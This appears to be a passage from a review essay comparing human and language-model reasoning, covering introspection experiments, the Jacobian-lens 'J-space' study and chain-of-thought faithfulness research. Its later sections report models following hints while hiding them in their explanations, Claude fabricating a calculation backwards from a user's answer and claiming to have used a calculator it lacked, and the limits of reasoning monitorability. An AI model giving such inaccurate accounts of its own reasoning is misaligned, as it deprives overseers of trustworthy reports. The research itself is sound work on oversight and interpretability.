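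The 48 comparisons are really 16, each repeated at three settings that hardly differed. They also count only the direction of a difference, not its size. Vankov and colleagues looked at 12 sums and found that gpt-oss-120b wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took clearly longer on the two-digit ones. The model seems to write more on problems that slow people down, but often not by a comparable amount.

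### Problems that are hard by any method

Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two, whether you count on fingers, work in columns or add angles on a circle. If the extra work comes from the problem, people and models will find the same problems hard even if they solve them in different ways. Dujmović, another critic of the study, compares this to a bird and a car. Both take longer to make a longer journey, but that doesn't show that they move in the same way.

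The match is not evidence of strong equivalence, and De Varda and colleagues don't claim it is. According to Hu and Wang, they respond to critics by defending the match as a fact about how much effort different problems require, and they leave open which procedure the models follow.

A shared pattern of difficulty would be better evidence that models and people solve problems the same way if it came from a quirk of one method. Their patterns differ in carrying, where models' mistakes cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10, while a child can forget any carry. Comparing attempts at the same problem can also reveal differences, because it removes the effect of some problems being harder than others.

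*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems, using data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On ARC, people who solved a puzzle had typically spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it, whereas models that failed a puzzle tended to have written more than models that solved it. Some people had apparently given up, since the median number of edits to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed human attempts and 79 in the slowest. The models kept going, and their failed attempts contained more words like "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of the same length.

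Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models, and the weaker ones may simply be wordier. The pattern was similar for intuitive judgements, though less certain for people. On the relational problems, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, although each model made only five to eight mistakes on them.

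I expect some of this difference comes from motivation rather than methods of reasoning, since a volunteer who is stuck on a puzzle has good reason to move on.

### Mistakes of the same kind

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In the argument "All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. So penguins are birds," the conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that older models also reason better when the content suggests the logically correct answer.

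One of their tests was the Wason selection task. It gives a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and four cards, and asks which cards you must turn over to check the rule. The right cards are the one showing P and the one showing that Q is false. People did badly overall, but better when the rule described a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. GPT-3.5 and two of Google's models also did better on realistic rules.

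Newer models seem to have largely lost this weakness. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) used a modified version of the task in English. Gemini got 100% right, Claude 98.3% and ChatGPT 84.9%, compared with 19.0% for people. But in Russian, ChatGPT scored 45.3%, slightly below the people tested. If ChatGPT had a general grasp of the logic, its score shouldn't depend so much on the language.

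A similar pattern had already appeared with trick questions. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes 150 of them. In one, a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size after 60 days, and the task is to say when it reached half that size. The answer is 59 days, but people are tempted to say 30. Small early models gave answers that made little sense, larger ones made the same mistakes as people, and ChatGPT mostly avoided them. If models made these mistakes because they reasoned like people, it would be odd for the mistakes to appear and then mostly disappear as the models improved.

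Models can also be less biased than people about causes. If a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely. People usually adjust too little. Most of the models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* didn't have this bias. They followed rules more closely than people, who seemed to allow for causes the problem hadn't mentioned.

The best recent evidence for shared mistakes comes from questions about everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on such questions. In one example, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder. People and models often got this wrong, but they did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71%. The model that matched them best, gemma-4-12b,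 got 61%, and its results across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so inattention can't explain all of the mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan then intervened on the models' neurons. Neurons that responded to specific content, such as whether a question mentioned a painting or Chicago, contributed more to the match with people than neurons that responded to the structure of the situation. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns.

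That conclusion is better supported for models, since nobody could intervene on the people. A person may also get the soup question wrong by assuming that a story mentions a stove for a reason, and a model could learn the same expectation from stories. The match with people's answers was weaker for the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% right) and GPT-5.2 (87%), than for gemma-4-12b.

### Reading while doing sums

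People rely more on plausibility to interpret a sentence when they are distracted. A distracted reader may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to distract models by mixing sums into sentences, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence. In a control condition, the model received the same mixed text but could ignore the sums.

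GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences more often when they had to do the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. Four other models did about as badly whether they had to do the sums or could ignore them, so their difficulty apparently came from the jumbled text.

Emura and Sugawara also tested people, but could use the data from only 14 of the 33 they recruited. These people were 6.4 percentage points more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones while doing sums. The gap was 3.5 points when they could ignore the sums and 2.5 with ordinary sentences. The researchers considered the group too small for statistical tests, but earlier experiments support the effect in people. People and the model could still make the same mistake for different reasons, because a person has to hold the sentence in memory while adding, whereas the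 model can look back at the whole text.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy and colleagues looked for mistakes one would expect from a system trained to predict text. They had GPT-4 decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same in both cases. A person who shifts the letters one by one might notice a slip more easily when the message makes sense, but would hardly show a gap this large.

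The same researchers later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, but it was still more accurate, and wrote fewer tokens, when the right answer was a likely string of words. This complicates the comparison with human response times, since a model may write more only because the answer is an unusual string of words. GPT-4 and o1 are both old, and the effect may be much smaller in current models.

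Models can also confuse a number's size with the digits used to write it. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh and colleagues asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The ratings reflected both the difference in size and the number of digits one would have to change to turn one number into the other. For example, 599 is much closer in size to 600 than to 999, but turning it into 999 takes one digit change, while turning it into 600 takes three. Context that made clear these were numbers reduced the influence of the digits but didn't remove it.

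Digits can evidently mislead people too, so the difference between people and models is less clear here than with the cipher. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes said that 798 was odd. Many of those who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400.

### Predicting people's choices

Centaur is a language model trained on psychology experiments to behave like a person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe adding new parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these parameters on the choices of about 60,000 people, keeping back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

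Centaur predicted the new participants' behaviour better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It could also predict choices in modified experiments. For example, after training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it could predict choices in a version about magic carpets.

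Centaur was also informative about difficulty. People tend to take longer when a choice is less clear-cut, so Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty to predict nearly four million response times. Their analysis accounted for 87% of the variation in those times with Centaur and 77% with the specialised models. Both figures include allowances for differences unrelated to Centaur, so the gap between them matters more than their size.

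Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. They took four experiments that it predicted especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. If Centaur understood the instructions, it should have predicted J every time. It still predicted people's real choices, less accurately than before but better than the specialised models. On two of the four tasks, it beat the specialised models even when it saw only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur uses statistical regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

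The misleading instruction is a slightly strange test, however, because Centaur was still given the participant's earlier choices, which weren't always J. A sensible person asked to predict that participant's next choice would also ignore the instruction. The test with only the earlier choices is more damaging, because it leaves almost nothing of the task to understand.

Critics also object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. Vankov and colleagues mention a memory test in which it repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model without such flaws would not tell psychologists much, because predicting behavior does not explain it. This seems right about how people decide, because Centaur's training rewarded it only for predicting their choices, which a model can learn to do without learning how they make them.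 But an accurate predictor can still help psychologists, for example by showing them which choices their own theories fail to predict.

A model's activations can predict human brain activity without the model and the brain solving problems the same way. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues scanned people as they learned unfamiliar games. A reasoning model came closest to the way people played, and its activations predicted brain activity about ten times as well as those of the other systems tested. This correlation could arise because the model and the brain both represent what is happening in the game, such as which objects matter, even if they use that information differently.

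### Learning to add in the same order

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* that a small network also learned arithmetic in the order that children do. They trained it on five-digit sums and tracked its errors on three parts of the task. It learned to add the two digits in a column first, then to include a carry from the column to the right. It had the most trouble with a carry that passes through several columns, as in 99,999 + 1. Methods that help people, such as writing out intermediate steps, also helped the network with multiplication. Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models may share cognitive processes with human learners.

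The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The network had a single layer and was trained only on arithmetic text, so it is very different from a model like Claude. The researchers compared it with earlier literature on human learning and didn't follow any children themselves. We would also expect almost any learner to follow this order, because reliably getting a column with a carry right requires being able to add its digits, and a carry through several columns depends on more digits than a carry from one.

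Children also learn in this order partly because teachers choose it. Teachers have them practise single-digit sums for a long time before showing them how to carry, while the network received random five-digit sums from the start. A better test would look for an order that the task doesn't force on the learner. For instance, children usually learn doubles such as 6 + 6 early, although 6 + 6 takes as many steps in column addition as 6 + 7.

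## Can a model tell you how it got an answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but it describes a different method when asked. Anthropic's researchers asked it for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

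The researchers also traced the computation in this conversation and found the same features as for the sum alone, so Claude hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. Its account is partly right, because it does have a feature for adding a 6 and a 9, but nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1.

According to the researchers, Claude learned to calculate and to explain by different processes. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers. It learned to calculate as training adjusted the network's connections to make its answers more accurate. Nobody had described the resulting method in writing, so Claude had no description of it to imitate.

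One example can show that a model's explanation may be wrong even when the task is easy and the answer is right, but not how often this happens or whether the researchers' diagnosis is correct. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to show how the sum is done, just as a teacher who rounds 59 up to 60 in her head might still talk about carrying when a pupil asks how she got 95. In that case, Claude's reply would be reasonable teaching, but still a false account of what it did. To find out whether a model can describe its own workings at all, researchers need cases where they know the internal state and a stock explanation wouldn't give the right answer.

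### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which parts of its activations a model can report. They describe a tool called the Jacobian lens, which they used mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens measures what an activation tends to make the model say. Suppose we slightly change the activation for one token at a middle layer. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final activations for that token and the tokens after it, which the model converts into words. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand texts and averaged them:

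J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ change in the activation at this layer)

They read an activation by multiplying it by J and converting the result into word probabilities in the model's usual way, which gives a ranked list of words. An activation can affect the next word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels out such effects, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

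Each word on the list has its own pattern in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of an activation that a small number of these patterns can reproduce, usually 25 or fewer. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When the researchers swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern, Claude named rugby. That result is not very surprising, since the lens finds patterns by their effect on words.

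A better test compared the J-space with the rest of Claude's representation of a concept. The researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the remainder into a part in the J-space and a part outside it. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the other part. Even that small effect disappeared when the researchers kept the J-space from changing.

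Claude also uses these patterns to reason without writing out the steps. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it needs to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials.

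Silent arithmetic can leave similar traces. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence that contained the word "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and then "seven". In the last few layers it showed only the next piece of the word. The 9 is an intermediate result that Claude never wrote down. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in that order in Claude Opus 4.5.

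The experiment shows that the 9 was in the form that Claude's reports draw on. But nobody asked Claude about the 9, so we don't know whether it would have reported it correctly. The lens also doesn't show how the words on its list are related. If "nine" and "seven" are both on the list, we still can't tell whether Claude could say that it had subtracted 2 from 9 to get 7.

Other information guides what Claude writes without entering the J-space. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. It answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages. So a question can bring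 information into the J-space, where Claude can report it, even if that information would otherwise stay outside.

### Are the shortcuts for addition out of reach?

These findings may explain why Claude said it had carried the 1, although the workspace experiments didn't test this. The shortcuts, "near 92" and "ends in 5", may lie outside the J-space. If so, Claude could report the answer but not the steps, and would instead give the explanation that people usually give.

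Adding two small numbers is routine for a model, and routine tasks often bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping one number word for another often failed to change the answers to questions about that number, and that the number words were barely present in the J-space before the swap. Claude may therefore calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would support the explanation.

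But the researchers offer another possible explanation, that Claude's representations of small numbers don't line up with the patterns for the number words. The lens finds only concepts with single-token names, and "ends in 5" doesn't have one, so the lens might miss the shortcut even if Claude could report it. The researchers also traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku but developed the lens on newer models.

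Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed the theory of how people represent numbers, also helped develop global workspace theory, the theory of consciousness that inspired the workspace study. According to this theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many other systems can use it, including the ones for speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see close parallels with the J-space, which is also small and holds information that the model can report and the rest of the network uses widely.

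They compare Claude's account of its addition with choice blindness, in which people explain choices they didn't make. They suspect that the J-space has a similar gap between what a system does and what it can report, though they say this isn't well documented yet. They think people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences. Loops of activity in the brain keep information in the workspace, whereas a forward pass has no such loops. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Claude behaves somewhat like this when its input is ambiguous, but the evidence is incomplete. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because they discussed drafts with the Anthropic team and suggested some of the experiments. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, while Gurnee and colleagues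 take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Researchers can find out whether a model's reports are accurate without settling that question.

### Planting a thought

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being introspective. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a language model only because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets three conditions besides accuracy. The report must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading what it has just written doesn't qualify. The model must also register the state as its own, and not just output a word that happens to be active inside it.

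Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. He recorded the activation that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern for "dust" while it was responding, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before the word appeared in its reply, and then named the right concept.

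Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still well below 20%. Claude also kept answering no to unrelated questions where no was the right answer, so the injections didn't simply make it more likely to say yes.

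The ability is unreliable. In one reply after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied noticing any injected thought, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Overly strong injections made the replies incoherent. When Lindsey asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, Claude often described how the thought felt, which nobody could check.

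Training strongly affects whether such reports mean anything. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Models trained only to predict text generally had many false alarms, and none of them did better on trials with an injected thought than on trials without one.

Gurnee and colleagues connected this test to the J-space. They started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the thought. Injecting the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as injecting the word's own pattern, while injecting the rest of the concept's pattern rarely worked, even at several times the strength. This fits the idea that reports draw on the J-space, although naming a thought is easier than noticing one.

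A model might also notice that something is wrong without knowing what, as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests only whether a model can tell that a disturbance occurred and where, so the model doesn't have to name a concept. The visible text stayed the same, so the model couldn't find the answer there. The researchers identified components that influence whether the model reports a disturbance and others that influence which position it gives. This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but it doesn't show that a model can describe how it calculated an answer.

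### Smaller models that notice nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to detect changes to their own computation in eight openly available models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In some trials, he altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, and in others he altered nothing. Each time, he asked the model whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.5007.

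In the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the interventions, a probe on the same activations detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained information the models could have reported. He also tested a model trained to report interventions. It was right in all 100 trials with an intervention and all 100 without one, including for kinds of intervention that weren't in its training. One of the models without this training always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with lower confidence when there had been an intervention.

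Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. That seems right for the models and interventions he tested. His broader claim, that current open models can't introspect on such changes, goes too far, because many open models have far more than 15 billion parameters. His results are compatible with Lindsey's, since the Claude models that did best were Anthropic's most capable at the time. The two studies also used different interventions, and some of Ferrara's may have been less related to concepts that a model can name.

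He also describes other researchers' criticism of the injection experiments. Singh and colleagues found that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. A model that reports an injected thought may therefore be detecting some anomaly without recognising that the anomaly is in its own processing.

### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

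You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behavior. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that if an outside observer with the same public evidence can describe a model's state as well as the model can, the model's own description may rest on that evidence too.

In an influential early test, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information that its behaviour didn't reveal.

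Song and colleagues found no such advantage in two other cases. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. They also studied models' reports of their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model can estimate its temperature from how erratic its writing is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that another model can estimate it equally well from the same prompt and text.

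These results are compatible, because a model can have privileged access to some facts about itself and not to others. But even if a model could clearly predict its own answers, that would not show that it knows how it reaches them. A model can predict its answer to 36 + 59 by doing the sum. Likewise, a person can predict that they will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without knowing how they remember it.

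Some researchers have trained models to explain their own activations and found that a model explains its activations better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from how the models are built, because a model's layers already work with its own activations, while another model's have to be translated first. This is a good objection to calling the result introspection, but the explanations would be just as useful if they were accurate.

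### Teaching a model to report on itself

Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate, and some recent experiments suggest that the model can learn more than its training examples contain. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the question were missing. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say what it would answer without the hint. The researchers could check its report by removing the hint, and they made the training examples by running the original model with and without it.

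Such examples go out of date, because training changes how the model behaves. By the end it may ignore a hint that the original model followed. Guo and colleagues limited this drift by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

λ sets the size of the penalty. Some drift remained, which let the researchers test whether the model had merely memorised its training data. If it had, its explanations would describe the original model whenever the original and trained models behaved differently. But in 79% of these cases, they matched the trained model's current behaviour. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% in one about refusing requests from users in different roles. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better.

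The researchers also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. When copying shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the model trained without it. Some correlation is expected because both tasks contain the same question, but the difference suggests that the penalty led the model to use more of the same computation for answering and explaining.

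The model may have learned to work through the question again as if the hint weren't there. That skill is useful, but it only shows which parts of the question matter. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has complete access to its computations. The method also wouldn't have corrected Claude's account of 36 + 59. Changing the 6 or the 9 changes the answer whether a model carries or uses an estimate, so the answers can't be used to label the true explanation.

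In Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, accurate reports emerged without any training on reports. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other respects. Each character valued an option according to a formula:

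value = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄ + p₅s₅

Each s is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each p is how much the character cares about that attribute. The researchers chose the p values at random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. They showed the model which option the character chose, but never the p values.

They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute mattered, and compared its reports with the preferences its choices implied. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

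Atkinson and colleagues think the reports improved because the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. The later version of the model did depend on changes about five or six layers earlier. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were also much more accurate than when they trained all 40. Among the Qwen models trained in the ordinary way, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. Two smaller ones tended to report preferences opposite to their choices.

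The researchers then looked for a way to tell whether a model reports accurately without checking its reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. However, all the accurate models were built on the version trained for 3,000 steps and all the inaccurate ones on the version trained for 1,000, so some of the difference may come from the longer training.

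This experiment comes closer than Guo's to asking a model how it reached a decision, because the weights show what went into each choice, but they don't show the steps. A model could correctly report that Gregor Samsa cares mostly about noise without knowing whether it had compared the washing machines one attribute at a time or all at once.

### Is this the same as human confabulation?

Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give a false account of their own thinking. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected. Outsiders could often guess those accounts, and someone who had never seen a trace of Claude's computation would also have guessed that it carried the 1.

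A person who adds 36 and 59 in columns can usually tell you right afterwards that they carried a 1. Claude is more like an adult who sees 3 + 2, says 5, and can't tell whether they remembered the answer or counted to it very quickly.

The false accounts probably also have different origins. Nisbett and Wilson's participants drew on beliefs about why people similar to them choose things. Claude learned from people's descriptions of their own methods, which may be quite accurate for people, and then applied one of them to itself, although it works differently.

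A model may have better access to its past states than a person does. People forget what they were thinking within seconds, whereas a model can retrieve information from its activations for earlier tokens. Lindsey showed that Claude Opus 4.1 makes some use of this. When he inserted an out-of-place "bread" into one of Claude's replies, Claude later called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional, so it was evidently checking what it had been about to say.

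In the choice-blindness experiment, by contrast, most people accepted a photograph they hadn't chosen. Claude's task was easier, though, because an out-of-place "bread" is much more noticeable than a swap between two faces. The injected pattern led Claude to claim a word it hadn't chosen, which shows that a model can have real access to its earlier states and still be easily fooled about them.

People who don't know how they got an answer can also say that it just came to them, as the students in Geneva did for most small sums. Claude could reasonably have said the same about its answer of 95, but people rarely explain how to add 36 and 59 that way in the kind of text it learned from.

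## How far can a model's explanation be relied on?

Claude had already answered 95 when it said it had carried the 1, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to the answer. Reasoning models write their steps before answering and can use them, so those steps are more likely to be faithful. Researchers have tested this mostly by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it.

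### Hints that models follow without saying so

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They arranged example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or they attributed an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues changed the models' answers but that the models' written reasoning never mentioned them.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked a reasoning model from the Qwen family which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly chose Mississippian. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, the model switched to Hohokam. One reply explained the switch faithfully, saying that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's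 choice. Another reply was unfaithful because it stated only that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders and left out the professor's influence.

When the professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, its explanation mentioned that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Explanations mentioned other hints less often. When a black square marked the right answers in a set of examples and R1 followed it, its explanation mentioned the square 25% of the time. When models changed their answers after the user just asked "Are you sure?", hardly any cited the question as the reason.

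Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Young then tried the same six kinds on 12 open models and examined 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one from an answer key that someone had accessed without permission (79.4%).

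R1 acknowledged hints 39%, 59% and 74.8% of the time in three studies. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the studies differed in what they counted as acknowledging a hint. On Young's data, a second way of judging the replies gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. In all three studies R1 often left out something that had changed its answer, but none of these percentages measures its faithfulness in general.

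Models may have left the hint out of some explanations because it had no effect on their answers. Young ran each question once with the hint and once without, and counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. But Chua and Evans found that models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason, about 1–5% of the time. Only about 11% of answers switched with the hint about an earlier conversation, so some of those switches may have been due to chance.

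Many people who use a reasoning model read only its final answer, which is much less informative than its reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, and neither the reasoning nor the answer did in 11.8%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. They may also just be brief, since the answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning.

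### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint can shape a written calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

Claude wrote its calculation in the normal order, starting with a cosine of about 0.8 and then multiplying by 5. But the trace shows that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's calculation consistently ended at the new one.

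In a version without a suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. Claude did much better at finding the square root of 0.64. The trace showed it working out the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though sometimes after second-guessing itself.

Claude wrote a faithful calculation when it could do the sum and an unfaithful one when it couldn't. The researchers chose these prompts because they largely expected what they would find, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. The traces also don't explain why Claude used the user's answer.

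### When the model needs its written reasoning

Claude's invented cosine didn't determine its answer, which came from the user. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a problem is too hard for one forward pass, the model has to write down at least some of the steps, and a reader can see what it is doing.

They had tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. They used graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer, and added hints that pointed to a wrong option. A simple hint stated the option in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find the option.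 They measured unfaithfulness as:

Δ = share of answers that follow the hint without mentioning it − share that choose the same option when there is no hint

With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, Δ fell close to zero for most models, and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its explanations nearly always mentioned this.

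Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models couldn't work out the complex hints or became less willing to follow the hints once they had to spell them out. Either way, most models rarely used a complex hint without disclosing it.

One model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a problem that another can solve without doing so. Dhoot and colleagues measured this need by subtracting each model's accuracy without written reasoning from its accuracy with it. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, the difference was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Written reasoning that shows how one model reaches its answers may therefore be less informative for a stronger model.

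The models usually mentioned the hint even when they could have worked it out silently. Every model, with every type of hint, followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues suspect that mentioning hints is a habit from training, which further training could remove.

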